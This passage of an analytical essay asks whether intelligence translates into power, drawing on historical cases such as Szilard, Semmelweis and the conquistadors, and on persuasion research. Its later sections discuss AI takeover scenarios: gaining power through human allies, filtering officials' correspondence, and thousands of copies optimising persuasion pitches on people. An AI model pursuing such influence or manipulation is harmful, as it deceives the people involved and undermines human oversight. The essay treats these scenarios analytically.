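Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee and provided $6,000 for research, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls a modest sum. When further money was slow to arrive, Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein. It was closer to blackmail than to argument, warning that Szilard would publish a paper explaining how a chain reaction could work unless the money came. The money soon arrived, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*.

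Historians disagree about how much the 1939 letter achieved. The museum calls it vital, but Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, points out that by early 1941 the committee had failed to convince the government's science administrators that a bomb was worth trying to build. The administrators changed their minds late that year, after British scientists concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought and sent someone to tell them. Katja Grace, in a case study summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), also finds that the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration. The two-year delay makes this account more convincing than the museum's.

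By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and Szilard worried about what the United States would do with its own bomb. He asked Einstein for another introduction to Roosevelt. In *Einstein's Second Letter to President Roosevelt* (1945), Einstein vouched for Szilard but admitted that he didn't know what Szilard wanted to say, because secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling him. Roosevelt died before seeing the letter. Szilard then took his case to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass his memorandum to the new president, Harry Truman.

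That July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a fairly moderate petition. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asks Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he has published the terms of surrender in detail and Japan, knowing them, has refused to surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and had long disliked Szilard, insisted that the petition go through official channels. The museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its route from Szilard to the physicist Arthur Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held on to it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as "Secret", and Truman never saw it.

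The petition's failure therefore shows nothing about whether it was persuasive. Szilard was also asking for something harder to grant than in 1939, when he had requested a little research money to help keep up with an enemy. Now he wanted the government to hold back a weapon it had spent years building.

Access might not have been enough, either. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr met both Winston Churchill and Roosevelt and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to avoid an arms race. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt said he agreed, but the following month the two leaders decided to keep the bomb secret and to put Bohr under surveillance.

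An AI system has no famous friend to sign its letters, and if thousands of copies wrote to the president, his staff would presumably treat the letters as junk mail. But an AI could do the job that Sachs or the Secretary of War's assistant did. If officials ask an AI to sort and summarise their correspondence, it affects which arguments reach them and in what words. Szilard never had a position like that. Suspicious officials can still ask to see an original letter, but only if they know it exists.

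### Hurting the listener's pride

Ignaz Semmelweis had excellent evidence, but his audience was bound to dislike it. In the 1840s he worked at Vienna's main maternity hospital, where medical students trained in one clinic and midwives in the other. Many more women died of childbed fever in the students' clinic. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying material from corpses on their hands after autopsies. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, by Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, describes how, from mid-May 1847, he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before touching a woman in labour.

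| Period | Where | Deaths from childbed fever |
|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | First clinic | 11.3% |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | First clinic | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | First clinic | 18.3% |
| July 1847, after handwashing began | First clinic | 1.2% |
| 1848 | Both clinics | 1.3% |
| 1854, under his successors | First clinic | 9.1% |

The second row comes from *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, which reanalyses Semmelweis's data. Before anybody used chlorine, the death rate had already fallen by more than half and then shot up again. In the summer of 1847 a sceptical colleague could therefore reasonably have put the new fall down to chance, but that was much harder to argue after a whole year at 1.3%. The hospital's older records also supported Semmelweis, since the death rate had typically been about 0.8% until the hospital introduced pathological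 anatomy in 1823.

Semmelweis's theory implied that doctors had been killing their patients. It also contradicted most doctors' beliefs about disease, which many attributed to bad air. It is hard to say how much of their resistance was wounded pride and how much was honest disagreement. Semmelweis did not help his case by publishing his main book only in 1861 and then writing open letters that called his opponents murderers. His critics understood the accusation, so this was not the communication gap that Hollingworth described.

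The reception was also less hostile than in the legend. In January 1852 a medical journal's notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, described Semmelweis's evidence as "overwhelming testimony". *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* reports that most European clinicians rejected his theory but many adopted the handwashing. Semmelweis lost most clearly in his own clinic. His successors, the brothers Carl and Gustav Braun, opposed his theory, and deaths climbed again even though the handwashing rule officially remained in force. Semmelweis suspected that the Brauns had encouraged students to ignore it.

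The surgeon Joseph Lister later had an easier time promoting a similar idea. He focused on disinfecting the air above the wound, so even doctors who blamed bad air for disease had no reason to object. He also didn't begin by telling surgeons that their own hands were the problem.

An AI could copy Lister's approach and adapt it to every listener. It has no reputation to defend, and it wouldn't lose its temper after repeated refusals. It could also speak to each doctor in private, where changing one's mind is less humiliating. However, tact is less useful when the listener has more than pride to lose. For example, a tobacco executive who privately accepts that cigarettes cause cancer still has a financial interest in selling them.

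### Being right without being believed

Thousands of readers refused to believe Marilyn vos Savant's answer to a puzzle, even though they had nothing at stake. The *Guinness Book of Records* had credited her with the world's highest IQ, 228, an old-style quotient based on a childhood test. The puzzle came from a reader, and she answered it in *Parade* magazine in September 1990. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, then offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch.

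She was right, provided that the host always opens a door with a goat and always offers the switch. The contestant's first choice is correct one time in three, and then switching loses. The other two times, the car is behind one of the two doors the contestant didn't pick, and the host has to open the one without it. Switching therefore wins two times in three.

About 10,000 people wrote in, nearly 1,000 of them with PhDs, and most said she was wrong, some very rudely. She explained the answer with new arguments in later columns, and finally asked schoolteachers to have their classes play the game many times and count the results. This convinced many people. Paul Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians of the 20th century, also rejected the answer until a friend showed him a computer simulation.

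Vos Savant's reputation for extraordinary intelligence didn't make readers defer to her. They changed their minds when they could check the answer themselves. An AI would be very good at helping people do this. It could give each of the 10,000 letter-writers a separate explanation and a simulation to run, and answer objections for as long as they liked. But this method works only for claims that people can test. An AI would have to rely on trust to make someone believe a lie or a forecast about the next 20 years of politics.

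### Losing to politics

John von Neumann had the access that Szilard lacked, and far more charm than Semmelweis. A mathematician who worked across many fields, he helped design the explosive system of the plutonium bomb. In the early 1950s he chaired a committee that urged the US Air Force to speed up the development of long-range nuclear missiles, and it did. In 1955 he joined the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme.

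Von Neumann also favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. But Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and Dwight Eisenhower's administration ruled it out too.

The missile committee answered a technical question for people who wanted better weapons. Whether to start a war was a moral and political decision, on which a mathematician had no special authority. It would also have affected allies and voters who had never heard of him. He probably had so much influence on weapons partly because he was helping the government do what it already wanted.

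Brilliant people can be badly wrong, and sometimes they fail to persuade because their listeners have better judgement. The rejection of preventive war seems to be an example. The attack would have killed enormous numbers of people, and the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange.

An AI adviser would probably face the same limits as von Neumann did, and it also can't hold public office. It could redraft a plan within seconds of a change in the political mood, but it couldn't speed up an election or a negotiation between allies. On technical questions, where officials already want help, it might be as influential as he was.

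### Effect, reward and control

Some people considered failures had enormous effects but gained little from them. Richard Trevithick, who died poor, showed that high-pressure steam could drive an engine small enough to move itself. In 1804 his locomotive pulled ten tons of iron along a Welsh tramway. Railways and steamships later depended on high-pressure steam, but other people made the money. Semmelweis also got little reward for promoting handwashing, which many hospitals adopted. LeCun's remark that Einstein was neither rich nor powerful leaves out how Einstein's work changed physics.

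Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast gives a possible reason why people's rewards don't match their effect on the world. Citing the economist Garett Jones, Patel writes that average IQ predicts how well a country does much better than IQ predicts one person's income. If clever people produce benefits that mostly go to others, as Trevithick did, their salaries will understate their effect. The national comparison is weak evidence for this, because rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores.

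The studies of income and high office therefore leave out much of the effect intelligent people have on the world. An AI doesn't need credit or a pension, and could greatly affect people who never learn it was involved.

Even people who change the world may not control how it changes. Trevithick had no say in where the railways went. Szilard helped, or at least tried, to start the American bomb project, but he couldn't influence how the government used the bomb. Catastrophic accounts of AI depend on a system that can steer events towards its own goals. These inventors and scientists are better evidence that intelligence can change the world than that it can control how the world changes.

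### When a small force won an empire

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses history to argue the opposite case. He argues that small groups have conquered huge regions with much less power than everybody else combined. Some people assume that an AI could take over the world only if it exceeded that combined power, which is close to Bostrom's threshold for a superpower.

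Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Many of these allies came from Tlaxcala, a city that had already been thinking about rebelling. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with the allies and took control of the whole region. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and kidnapped the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, against enemies whose technology was much closer to his own.

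The essay attributes these successes to a moderate lead in technology and greater skill in strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors owed that skill largely to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, for example, while the Incas had never dealt with a conquistador. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training could have conquered Mexico.

Readers objected that disease explained most of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox killed many people in Mexico and wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. Kokotajlo answered that disease didn't help Afonso, and that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the Aztecs and Incas far stronger than the invaders on paper. One critic objected that a society that has lost most of its people may be unable to organise any resistance at all. Other readers thought the essay underrated horses, steel and Portuguese ships, or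 noted that Afonso took trading ports rather than whole civilisations. After reading several histories of the conquests, Kokotajlo reported in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, knowing much more but having the same overall opinion.

The objections about disease and technology weaken the comparison with AI, but they don't remove its point about persuasion. Cortés could not have taken the capital with 1,000 men. He needed tens of thousands of allies, and he didn't have to talk them into fighting because they had their own reasons to hate the Aztecs. An AI might similarly gain power by advising one side in a human conflict, as the essay suggests.

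These stories don't show, however, that the conquerors were more intelligent than their opponents. They had better weapons and more experience, and their claim to speak for a powerful king may have helped them get a hearing. A new AI system might have none of these advantages, although it could read everything historians have written about people who had them.

### Why stories can't give a failure rate

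The essay says the conquerors had few failures to set against their successes, but some failures were famous. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. Anyone estimating a small invading force's chances would need to count every such expedition, including the obscure ones.

The same applies to stories of neglected genius. Suppose 10,000 brilliant people have had an important idea to promote. If 5% of them failed, there would be 500 failures to write about, and if 95% failed, there would be 9,500. Either way, a writer could easily find half a dozen good stories, and readers couldn't tell from them which figure was right.

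The cases we hear about are also a biased sample. Semmelweis is famous because later doctors proved him largely right. If nobody had rediscovered his idea, we wouldn't know that a good idea had been ignored, so complete failures are missing from the record. We also hear less about brilliant people who quickly persuaded everyone, because their stories are dull. The first bias makes failure look rarer than it is and the second makes it look more common, and nobody knows which is larger.

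Montour complains about a "Sidis fallacy", the belief that talent like Sidis's rarely comes to anything. Wiener had a similar childhood, with an equally domineering father, and became one of the important scientists of the century. Adolf Berle, who was brought up on the same educational ideas, became an assistant secretary of state. Generalizing from these two would be as misleading as generalizing from Sidis. Estimating how often such talent comes to something requires a group chosen before their outcomes are known, like Terman's gifted children, and a comparison group of ordinary people.

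Single cases can show how a failure happens, which lets us ask whether an AI would fail in the same way.

| Cause of failure | What might help an AI | What might still hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| No desire to act (Sidis) | **Motive:** a user can supply one | **Motive:** its developers may have trained it to refuse |
| No access or authority (Szilard) | **Copies:** it can work for many officials and their assistants at once | **Legal standing:** it can't hold office or sign an order |
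| Listeners with pride or interests at stake (Semmelweis) | **Stamina:** it can try again, tactfully and in private | **Trust:** listeners may ask whose side it is on, and their interests don't change |
| Listeners who don't believe a correct answer (vos Savant) | **Speed and copies:** it can build a demonstration for every doubter | **Trust:** many claims are impossible to check |
| Political opposition (von Neumann) | **Speed:** it can revise a plan as soon as the mood changes | **Legal standing:** elected leaders decide, at a human pace |

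## Does the human record limit what a far more intelligent mind could do?

The test scores and life stories all come from humans, so they bear on the first two premises of the sceptical argument. The third premise extends the pattern to minds far above the human range. People who worry about superhuman AI reject this step because they think humans are too similar to one another to reveal much about very different minds. Sceptics answer that humans dominate other animals because of culture rather than brainpower, and that persuasion may have a limit that no amount of intelligence can raise.

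### How alike are human minds?

Chollet argued that if intelligence brought power, people with exceptional IQs would already have it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied for the institute that Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. He compared humans to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments.

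His reason is genetic. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each one. Only about one person in 1,000 (½ to the power of 10) would have all ten, and most of that person's children wouldn't inherit the full set. Natural selection therefore can't build complicated machinery that only a few people have. Geniuses must have much the same machinery as everyone else, perhaps in better condition.

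Yudkowsky also argues that if the most capable human set a limit for machines, the most capable chimpanzee should have set one for us. Yet people have walked on the Moon, though no chimpanzee has ever built a rocket. His other counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. In three days of playing against itself, it worked out enough strategy to beat the world's masters, which no human could do alone.

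These examples show that the best human performance isn't always the limit of what is possible, but they don't show that an AI could exceed it in persuasion. AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. An AI that practises persuasion on a copy of itself learns how to persuade that copy. It still needs real listeners, or a very good simulation of them, to find out what works on people.

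It is also debatable how narrow the human range is. The range of brain sizes is narrow. One SD among people is roughly 10%, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, so counting in steps of 10%, the average chimpanzee is between 11 and 12 human SDs below the average person. But AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that people's performance varies widely. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* describes a learning task from the 1960s on which chimpanzees needed 1,310 attempts, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. By that measure, the gap between the children and the best humans was slightly larger than the gap between the children and the chimpanzees, though the children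 would have improved with age.

Chess programs took about 40 years to climb from a rating of 1300, typical of a modest club player, to the world champion's 2800. That seems slow if the whole human range is a tiny part of the scale. AlphaGo Zero's three days are consistent with this because they were the training time for one finished program, while researchers spent the 40 years improving their programs.

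AI Impacts concludes that we can't infer much from human variation in either direction. Harmful mutations keep appearing, so people would differ in ability however easy or hard it was to improve on the human brain. Breaking a random part makes most machines worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make them better. If geniuses are mostly people with fewer broken parts, we can learn little from them about what a better design could do or how hard it would be to build.

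### What von Neumann's life is evidence for

Von Neumann is a test case because few people have been more intelligent, yet he didn't run the world. Yudkowsky replies that we can easily imagine a world where von Neumann achieved exactly what he did in ours, but where a far more intelligent mind could do extraordinary things.

We can put this as a comparison of likelihoods. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if that hypothesis made the evidence more likely. In this case,

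new odds = old odds × P(his life, if returns level off) / P(his life, if returns rise steeply)

where "returns" means the extra power that comes from intelligence above von Neumann's level. Suppose a life like his had a 95% chance of happening if returns level off and a 90% chance if they rise steeply. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then put about 51% on levelling off, which is hardly a change.

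A sceptic could cite other geniuses besides von Neumann. Twenty in all, with the same likelihoods, would raise the 51% to about 75% if each life were independent evidence. But if von Neumann gained little power because human brains are too similar to one another, the same explanation covers the other 19, and their lives add almost no further evidence.

If no human life could be evidence against steep returns, Yudkowsky's side can't use human lives as evidence for them either, and needs evidence from elsewhere. The human record does count against a steep rise that begins within the human range. The studies of gifted children and of later careers found relationships close to a straight line, with no sudden jump near the top.

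### How a strong relationship can look weak

Intelligence could strongly affect influence across all possible minds and still correlate only weakly with it among humans, because humans span only a small part of the range of possible intelligence. This effect, called range restriction, also lowers the correlation between intelligence and grades within a single type of German school.

Imagine a wide range of minds, from far below human level to far above it, with intelligence and influence both measured in SDs of that whole range. If the relationship is a straight line with correlation *r*, then

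influence = *r* × intelligence + everything else

where "everything else" has an SD of √(1 − *r*²). Now look only at humans. Let *u* be the spread of intelligence among humans divided by the spread across the wide range. Intelligence now contributes an SD of only *ru* to influence, while charm, luck and the rest contribute as much as before. The correlation among humans is intelligence's contribution divided by the total spread:

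*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If *r* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.1, the top of the fraction is 0.09 and the bottom is about 0.445, so *r*′ is about 0.2.

| Human spread as a share of the wide range's spread | Correlation among humans, if it is 0.9 across the wide range |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.90 |
| A half | 0.72 |
| A fifth | 0.38 |
| A tenth | 0.20 |
| A twentieth | 0.10 |

The formula can also convert a correlation among humans into one across the wide range. If the human spread in intelligence is a tenth of the whole, the correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and influence in the earlier worked example corresponds to about 0.93 across the wide range. The correlation of 0.04 between intelligence and sales figures would become 0.37, though a correlation of exactly zero would stay at zero however wide the range.

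However, the calculation assumes that the straight line continues outside the human range, which is what the two sides disagree about. If influence stops rising just above von Neumann's level, the correlation among humans could still be 0.2, but the figure of 0.9 would be wrong. Nobody knows *u* either, because IQ has no true zero and no scale yet covers both people and machines. So the formula shows only that weak correlations among humans are compatible with a superintelligence being powerful or persuasive.

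### Charisma comes from the brain too

Yudkowsky has long complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, or a professor who can't cope outside a university. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, agrees that nerds don't run the world. But it uses "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice, rather than what separates nerds from pop stars. Charisma also comes from the brain, it argues, so an orator who moves a crowd to tears is using intelligence in this sense, just as an engineer is.

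That is a good answer to anyone who thinks charisma is beyond a machine in principle. If brains produce charisma by processing information, a computer might too. But a machine that becomes superb at mathematics won't necessarily become charming. Riding a bicycle and learning Portuguese both depend on the brain, and people can be good at either without the other. Counting charisma as part of intelligence also makes any superintelligence persuasive by definition, which is the same problem as defining intelligence as success.

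Some of a speaker's charisma also comes from outside the brain. Height, a pleasant voice and a famous name all help, and a text-only chatbot has neither height nor a voice.

### Was it brains or culture?

Comparing humans with chimpanzees suggests that a modest improvement in brains produced an enormous gain in power. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, objects that this is a single case. Chimpanzees are cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but they don't rule the leopards, which sometimes kill them. The post suggests that humans may have crossed some threshold that other animals haven't reached, and leaves open whether another one lies above us.

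The writer David Chapman, quoted by a reader of the post, argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says powerful technology began to accumulate only in the last few thousand years, apparently through cultural evolution and without any increase in innate intelligence. Chapman probably understates what prehistoric people could do, since they were cooking food and living in very different climates long before they farmed. But the industrial revolution certainly wasn't caused by a sudden increase in the innate intelligence of the British.

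The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the fullest case for culture. *The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2016) describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who became stranded in the Australian interior in the early 1860s. They couldn't hunt or fish effectively, though even local teenagers knew how to get food there. They had seen local people make bread from a fern called nardoo, which is toxic unless prepared properly, but they didn't remove the poison. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes 27 experienced American frontiersmen who set off across Panama in 1854, ignoring the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. When their fish-hook broke, they couldn't make another, and six of them died.

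Henrich concludes that human technology comes mainly from each generation copying what works, often without knowing why, and adding a little before passing it on, rather than from individual brainpower. People in the Americas traditionally added wood ash to maize, which releases a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked people why they did this, they said it was just their custom. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* goes further and argues that innovations don't depend on particular innovators, just as thoughts don't depend on particular neurons.

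Comparisons with apes offer some support. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, chimpanzees and orangutans do almost as well as human toddlers in tests of spatial reasoning, tool use and understanding causes, but humans are much better at learning by watching others. Henrich adds that people get much smarter between the ages of two and a half and 25, while apes don't. But some of that growth must come from the brain maturing as well as from culture.

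Evidence on whether bigger groups build better technology is mixed. Henrich cites a comparison of ten societies in Oceania, where larger islands had more tools and more complicated ones. He also argues that Tasmanians lost useful technologies, including fishing spears and bone tools, over the thousands of years after rising seas cut them off from Australia. In an experiment he describes, people learned to copy a picture with difficult editing software, then passed their work and written tips to the next "generation". After ten generations, everyone who could learn from five predecessors was more skilled than everyone who could learn from only one.

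An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, flight distances improved over the generations when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they had two or four. The extra planes may have overloaded people's working memory. The paper also cites an archaeological review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, such as canoes, after their isolation. So it is doubtful that a larger group always accumulates knowledge faster, but people could depend on inherited knowledge even if it doesn't.

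The cultural explanation weakens the argument from chimpanzees. It means that better brains alone didn't put anyone on the Moon, and that a superintelligent baby born 50,000 years ago might have achieved very little. But brains still matter, because the ability to absorb a culture is itself a feature of the human brain. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none learned to say more than a few words. A language model also starts with a huge written record of human culture, so it is in a much better position than Burke and Wills were.

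### Clever people and clever nations

Garett Jones claims that IQ matters more for countries than for individuals, which also casts doubt on the idea that power comes from individual brilliance. Patel explains this by saying that intelligent people cooperate and save more, which benefits their neighbours. If so, an isolated genius may gain little from intelligence while a society of fairly clever people becomes rich.

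A strong correlation between countries isn't good evidence for such benefits, though, because averaging removes most individual luck. Suppose income depends on intelligence with a correlation of just 0.2, the rest is personal luck, and nobody benefits from anyone else's intelligence. Take groups of 10,000 people whose average intelligence varies with an SD of half a personal SD. Luck almost cancels out within each group, so the correlation between average intelligence and average income rises to more than 0.99. Real countries also have luck that affects everybody at once, such as oil or a war, which lowers the correlation. To show that clever people help their neighbours, Jones also needs to show that an extra point of average IQ raises a country's average income by more than an extra point of IQ raises one person's income.

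The data on national IQ are also poor. The best-known figures come from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who published estimates for 185 countries in 2002. They had no test results for 104 of these, so they guessed from the scores of similar or neighbouring countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from a group of children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. Many of the other samples were small or unrepresentative, and critics have accused the pair of leaving out studies with higher scores from Africa.

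Even with perfect data, the effect of prosperity on test scores would remain a problem, and that effect may be large. Average scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the 20th century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Jones may still be right that intelligence has large benefits for other people, but national IQ scores can't establish how large.

### A society made of copies

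An AI could run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is the usual reply to the sceptical argument that, if power comes from groups, a single AI might be as helpless as a single explorer. A reader of Patel's essay imagines each copy having a great physicist's knowledge and Donald Trump's social instincts. Readers of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* add that training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, whereas software can copy itself in minutes and doesn't grow old.

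MIRI's reply to Chollet also argues that humans combine their brainpower badly. The world chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with four strong players to guide them. Copies of an AI that exchanged information faster than people can talk might waste less of their combined ability.

A society of AI copies may be weak in one respect, because its members think alike. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three things that drive innovation in a group: how connected its members are, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much they differ. AI copies could do extremely well on the first two and badly on the third. If one copy misjudges what voters want, the rest will probably make the same mistake, although developers could give them different instructions or use a mix of models.

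For persuasion, the main advantage of a group is that it can learn from more conversations. Suppose a salesperson wants to know whether a new pitch works on 11% of customers when the old one works on 10%. By the usual statistical standards, they would have to try each pitch on about 15,000 people. At ten conversations a day and 250 working days a year, that would take 12 years. A thousand copies of an AI, each having 100 conversations a day, would finish in under eight hours, and every copy could then use the better pitch straight away.

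This suggests that even the best human persuaders may have missed many small improvements, because no one lives long enough to notice them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that organisations already test advertisements and fundraising emails on millions of people, and so have found many of these improvements. But they mostly test fixed messages. They have had much less opportunity to test what to say in the middle of a private conversation, such as after a customer mentions a divorce.

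### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

Games differ in how far extra ability keeps improving results. In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can always force a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. In chess, programs now have ratings hundreds of points above any human's, although it once looked as though the world champion might be near the limit. On the standard rating scale, a player with an 800-point lead should score about 99% of the available points.

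Persuasion has an upper limit, since nobody can persuade more than 100% of an audience. The dispute is about how close the best humans already are to the highest share anyone could reach. It has to be settled separately for each request, because almost anybody can persuade a thirsty person to accept a glass of water, but perhaps nobody could talk a contented parent into abandoning a child.

Persuasion is less predictable than chess because the same person may agree on Monday and refuse on Tuesday after a bad night's sleep. This unpredictability limits how sure a persuader can be of winning over one particular person, but it matters much less with a crowd. Similarly, luck decides many single hands of poker, but skill still shows over thousands of them. A persuader who needs any 100 people out of a million can ignore unpredictability that would ruin a plan that depends on persuading one guard.

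Listeners also adapt, unlike the rules of chess. Henrich argues that people have evolved defences against manipulation because they rely so heavily on learning from others. They look at what most people around them do and whether speakers act as if they believe their own words. A preacher who gives away a fortune is more convincing than one who only recommends doing so. An AI has no fortune to give away and can't go hungry for a cause, so it can't show sincerity through such sacrifices. But Henrich also thinks that people have evolved to trust what they learn from others, often above their own experience, and to pay attention to those who already have everyone else's attention. A system that millions of people consult every day benefits from both tendencies.

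A listener can also decide in advance not to listen. One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly makes swerving impossible beats a cleverer opponent who can still swerve. Similarly, a bank clerk who must refuse every transfer without a second signature doesn't need to win an argument with the caller. In that narrow setting, the clerk has a simple strategy that no amount of skill can beat, as in noughts and crosses. The caller's best chance is to find another clerk or persuade whoever writes the rules.

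Such defences have drawbacks, and people can't refuse to listen to everyone. Someone who ignored all unfamiliar arguments would also miss good medical advice. So there are probably limits on what persuasion can achieve with particular requests and against particular safeguards, but no single limit on persuasion as a whole. Experiments can measure how persuasive current systems are, and field studies can measure how little persuasion moves most people outside the laboratory.

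### Combining the strengths of many persuaders

An AI may be able to exceed the best human persuaders without discovering anything new about persuasion. Each speaker persuades only some people, and who those people are varies from speaker to speaker. Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI could go well beyond the human peak without hypnosis or impossibly good arguments. A system that only equalled the best person in every setting would be more versatile than any human.

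Suppose 20 persuaders can each sway 10% of the population, and each one's success with a given person is independent of the others'. The chance that a person resists all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A system that could match every one of the 20 would therefore sway about 88%, almost nine times as many people as any of them alone.

The result depends heavily on independence, which is unlikely because some people are generally easier to persuade than others. The 20 groups would therefore overlap more than if they were independent. In the table, part of the population is assumed to be immune to all 20 persuaders, and everyone else is assumed to be equally open to each. Each persuader still sways 10% of the whole population in every row.

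| People open to persuasion | Chance that each persuader sways one of them | People swayed by at least one of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 20% | 49% |
| 25% | 40% | 25% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

If half the population is immune, the combined persuader reaches nearly everyone in the other half and no one else. If all 20 persuaders appeal to the same 10%, combining them adds nothing. But the groups could also overlap less than chance would predict, for instance if some persuaders appealed mainly to the left and others to the right, and then 88% would be too low. The true figure will vary by subject, and nobody has measured it for the world's best persuaders.

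The system also has to find the approach that works on each listener. If it picks one of the 20 at random and gets a single try, it sways only 10% of listeners, like everybody else. If it tries them one after another, the listener may grow suspicious. If each failure cut the chance of success at the next attempt by a fifth, 20 attempts would sway about 40% of people, even if everyone were open to persuasion. Knowing the listener well would help a great deal, because the system could start with the approach most likely to work.

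One speaker also can't always borrow another's strengths. A war hero may persuade people to support a peace treaty because of their service in the war, and a village priest may persuade them because he has led the village's funerals for 30 years. An AI could copy their words, but it couldn't claim their pasts without lying. It has more freedom in private conversations than a politician has in public, since it can be blunt with one person and gentle with the next. It has less of that freedom if those people tell each other what it said.

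Even at 88%, the combined persuader would do only as well as the 20 humans would if they visited everybody in turn. It would count as superhuman on Linch's scale because it outdoes each of them, but it wouldn't have Bostrom's superpower, which requires outdoing all of them together. In practice, though, a digital system might be able to visit a whole population, which 20 busy people can't do.

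## Do more capable AI systems persuade better?

Larger AI models are slightly more persuasive than smaller ones, but how developers train and instruct a model often matters more than its size. By 2026, leading models were more persuasive than champion debaters in typed conversations. That advantage disappeared when researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, so it is debatable how much of the advantage came from intelligence.

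### What size adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with a chatbot between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

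The researchers measured persuasion as the difference, in percentage points (pp), between these participants' average final agreement and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. If agreement averages 58 after the conversations and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 pp.

Each tenfold increase in scale added about 1.6 pp. Scale here means training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model's initial training on text. For the open models it equals roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The fitted line is

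persuasive effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(training compute)

The largest model, xAI's Grok-3, was trained with about 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest, so the trend line puts it 7.6 percentage points ahead. By the same line, a model with 100 times the compute of the leading models of the time would gain only another 3.2 points.

The researchers gave some open models identical further training for conversation, so that they differed mainly in scale. Among these models, a tenfold increase in scale added 1.8 percentage points (pp) to the change in people's opinions. Among models that companies had further trained by their own methods, it added only 0.3 pp (margin of error −1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) or Grok-3 (9.1 pp), which are both probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also moved them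 3.5 pp more than the August 2024 version, which is probably the same size. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 pp, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain 3.5 pp from scale alone.

Larger models may persuade better partly because of basic skills such as writing coherently and staying on topic. In an earlier experiment by Hackenburg's group, which used single written messages, the advantage of larger models mostly disappeared after the researchers adjusted for these two factors. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) cites that result as a reason to ask whether persuasion tests measure anything beyond general ability.

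### Testing capability directly

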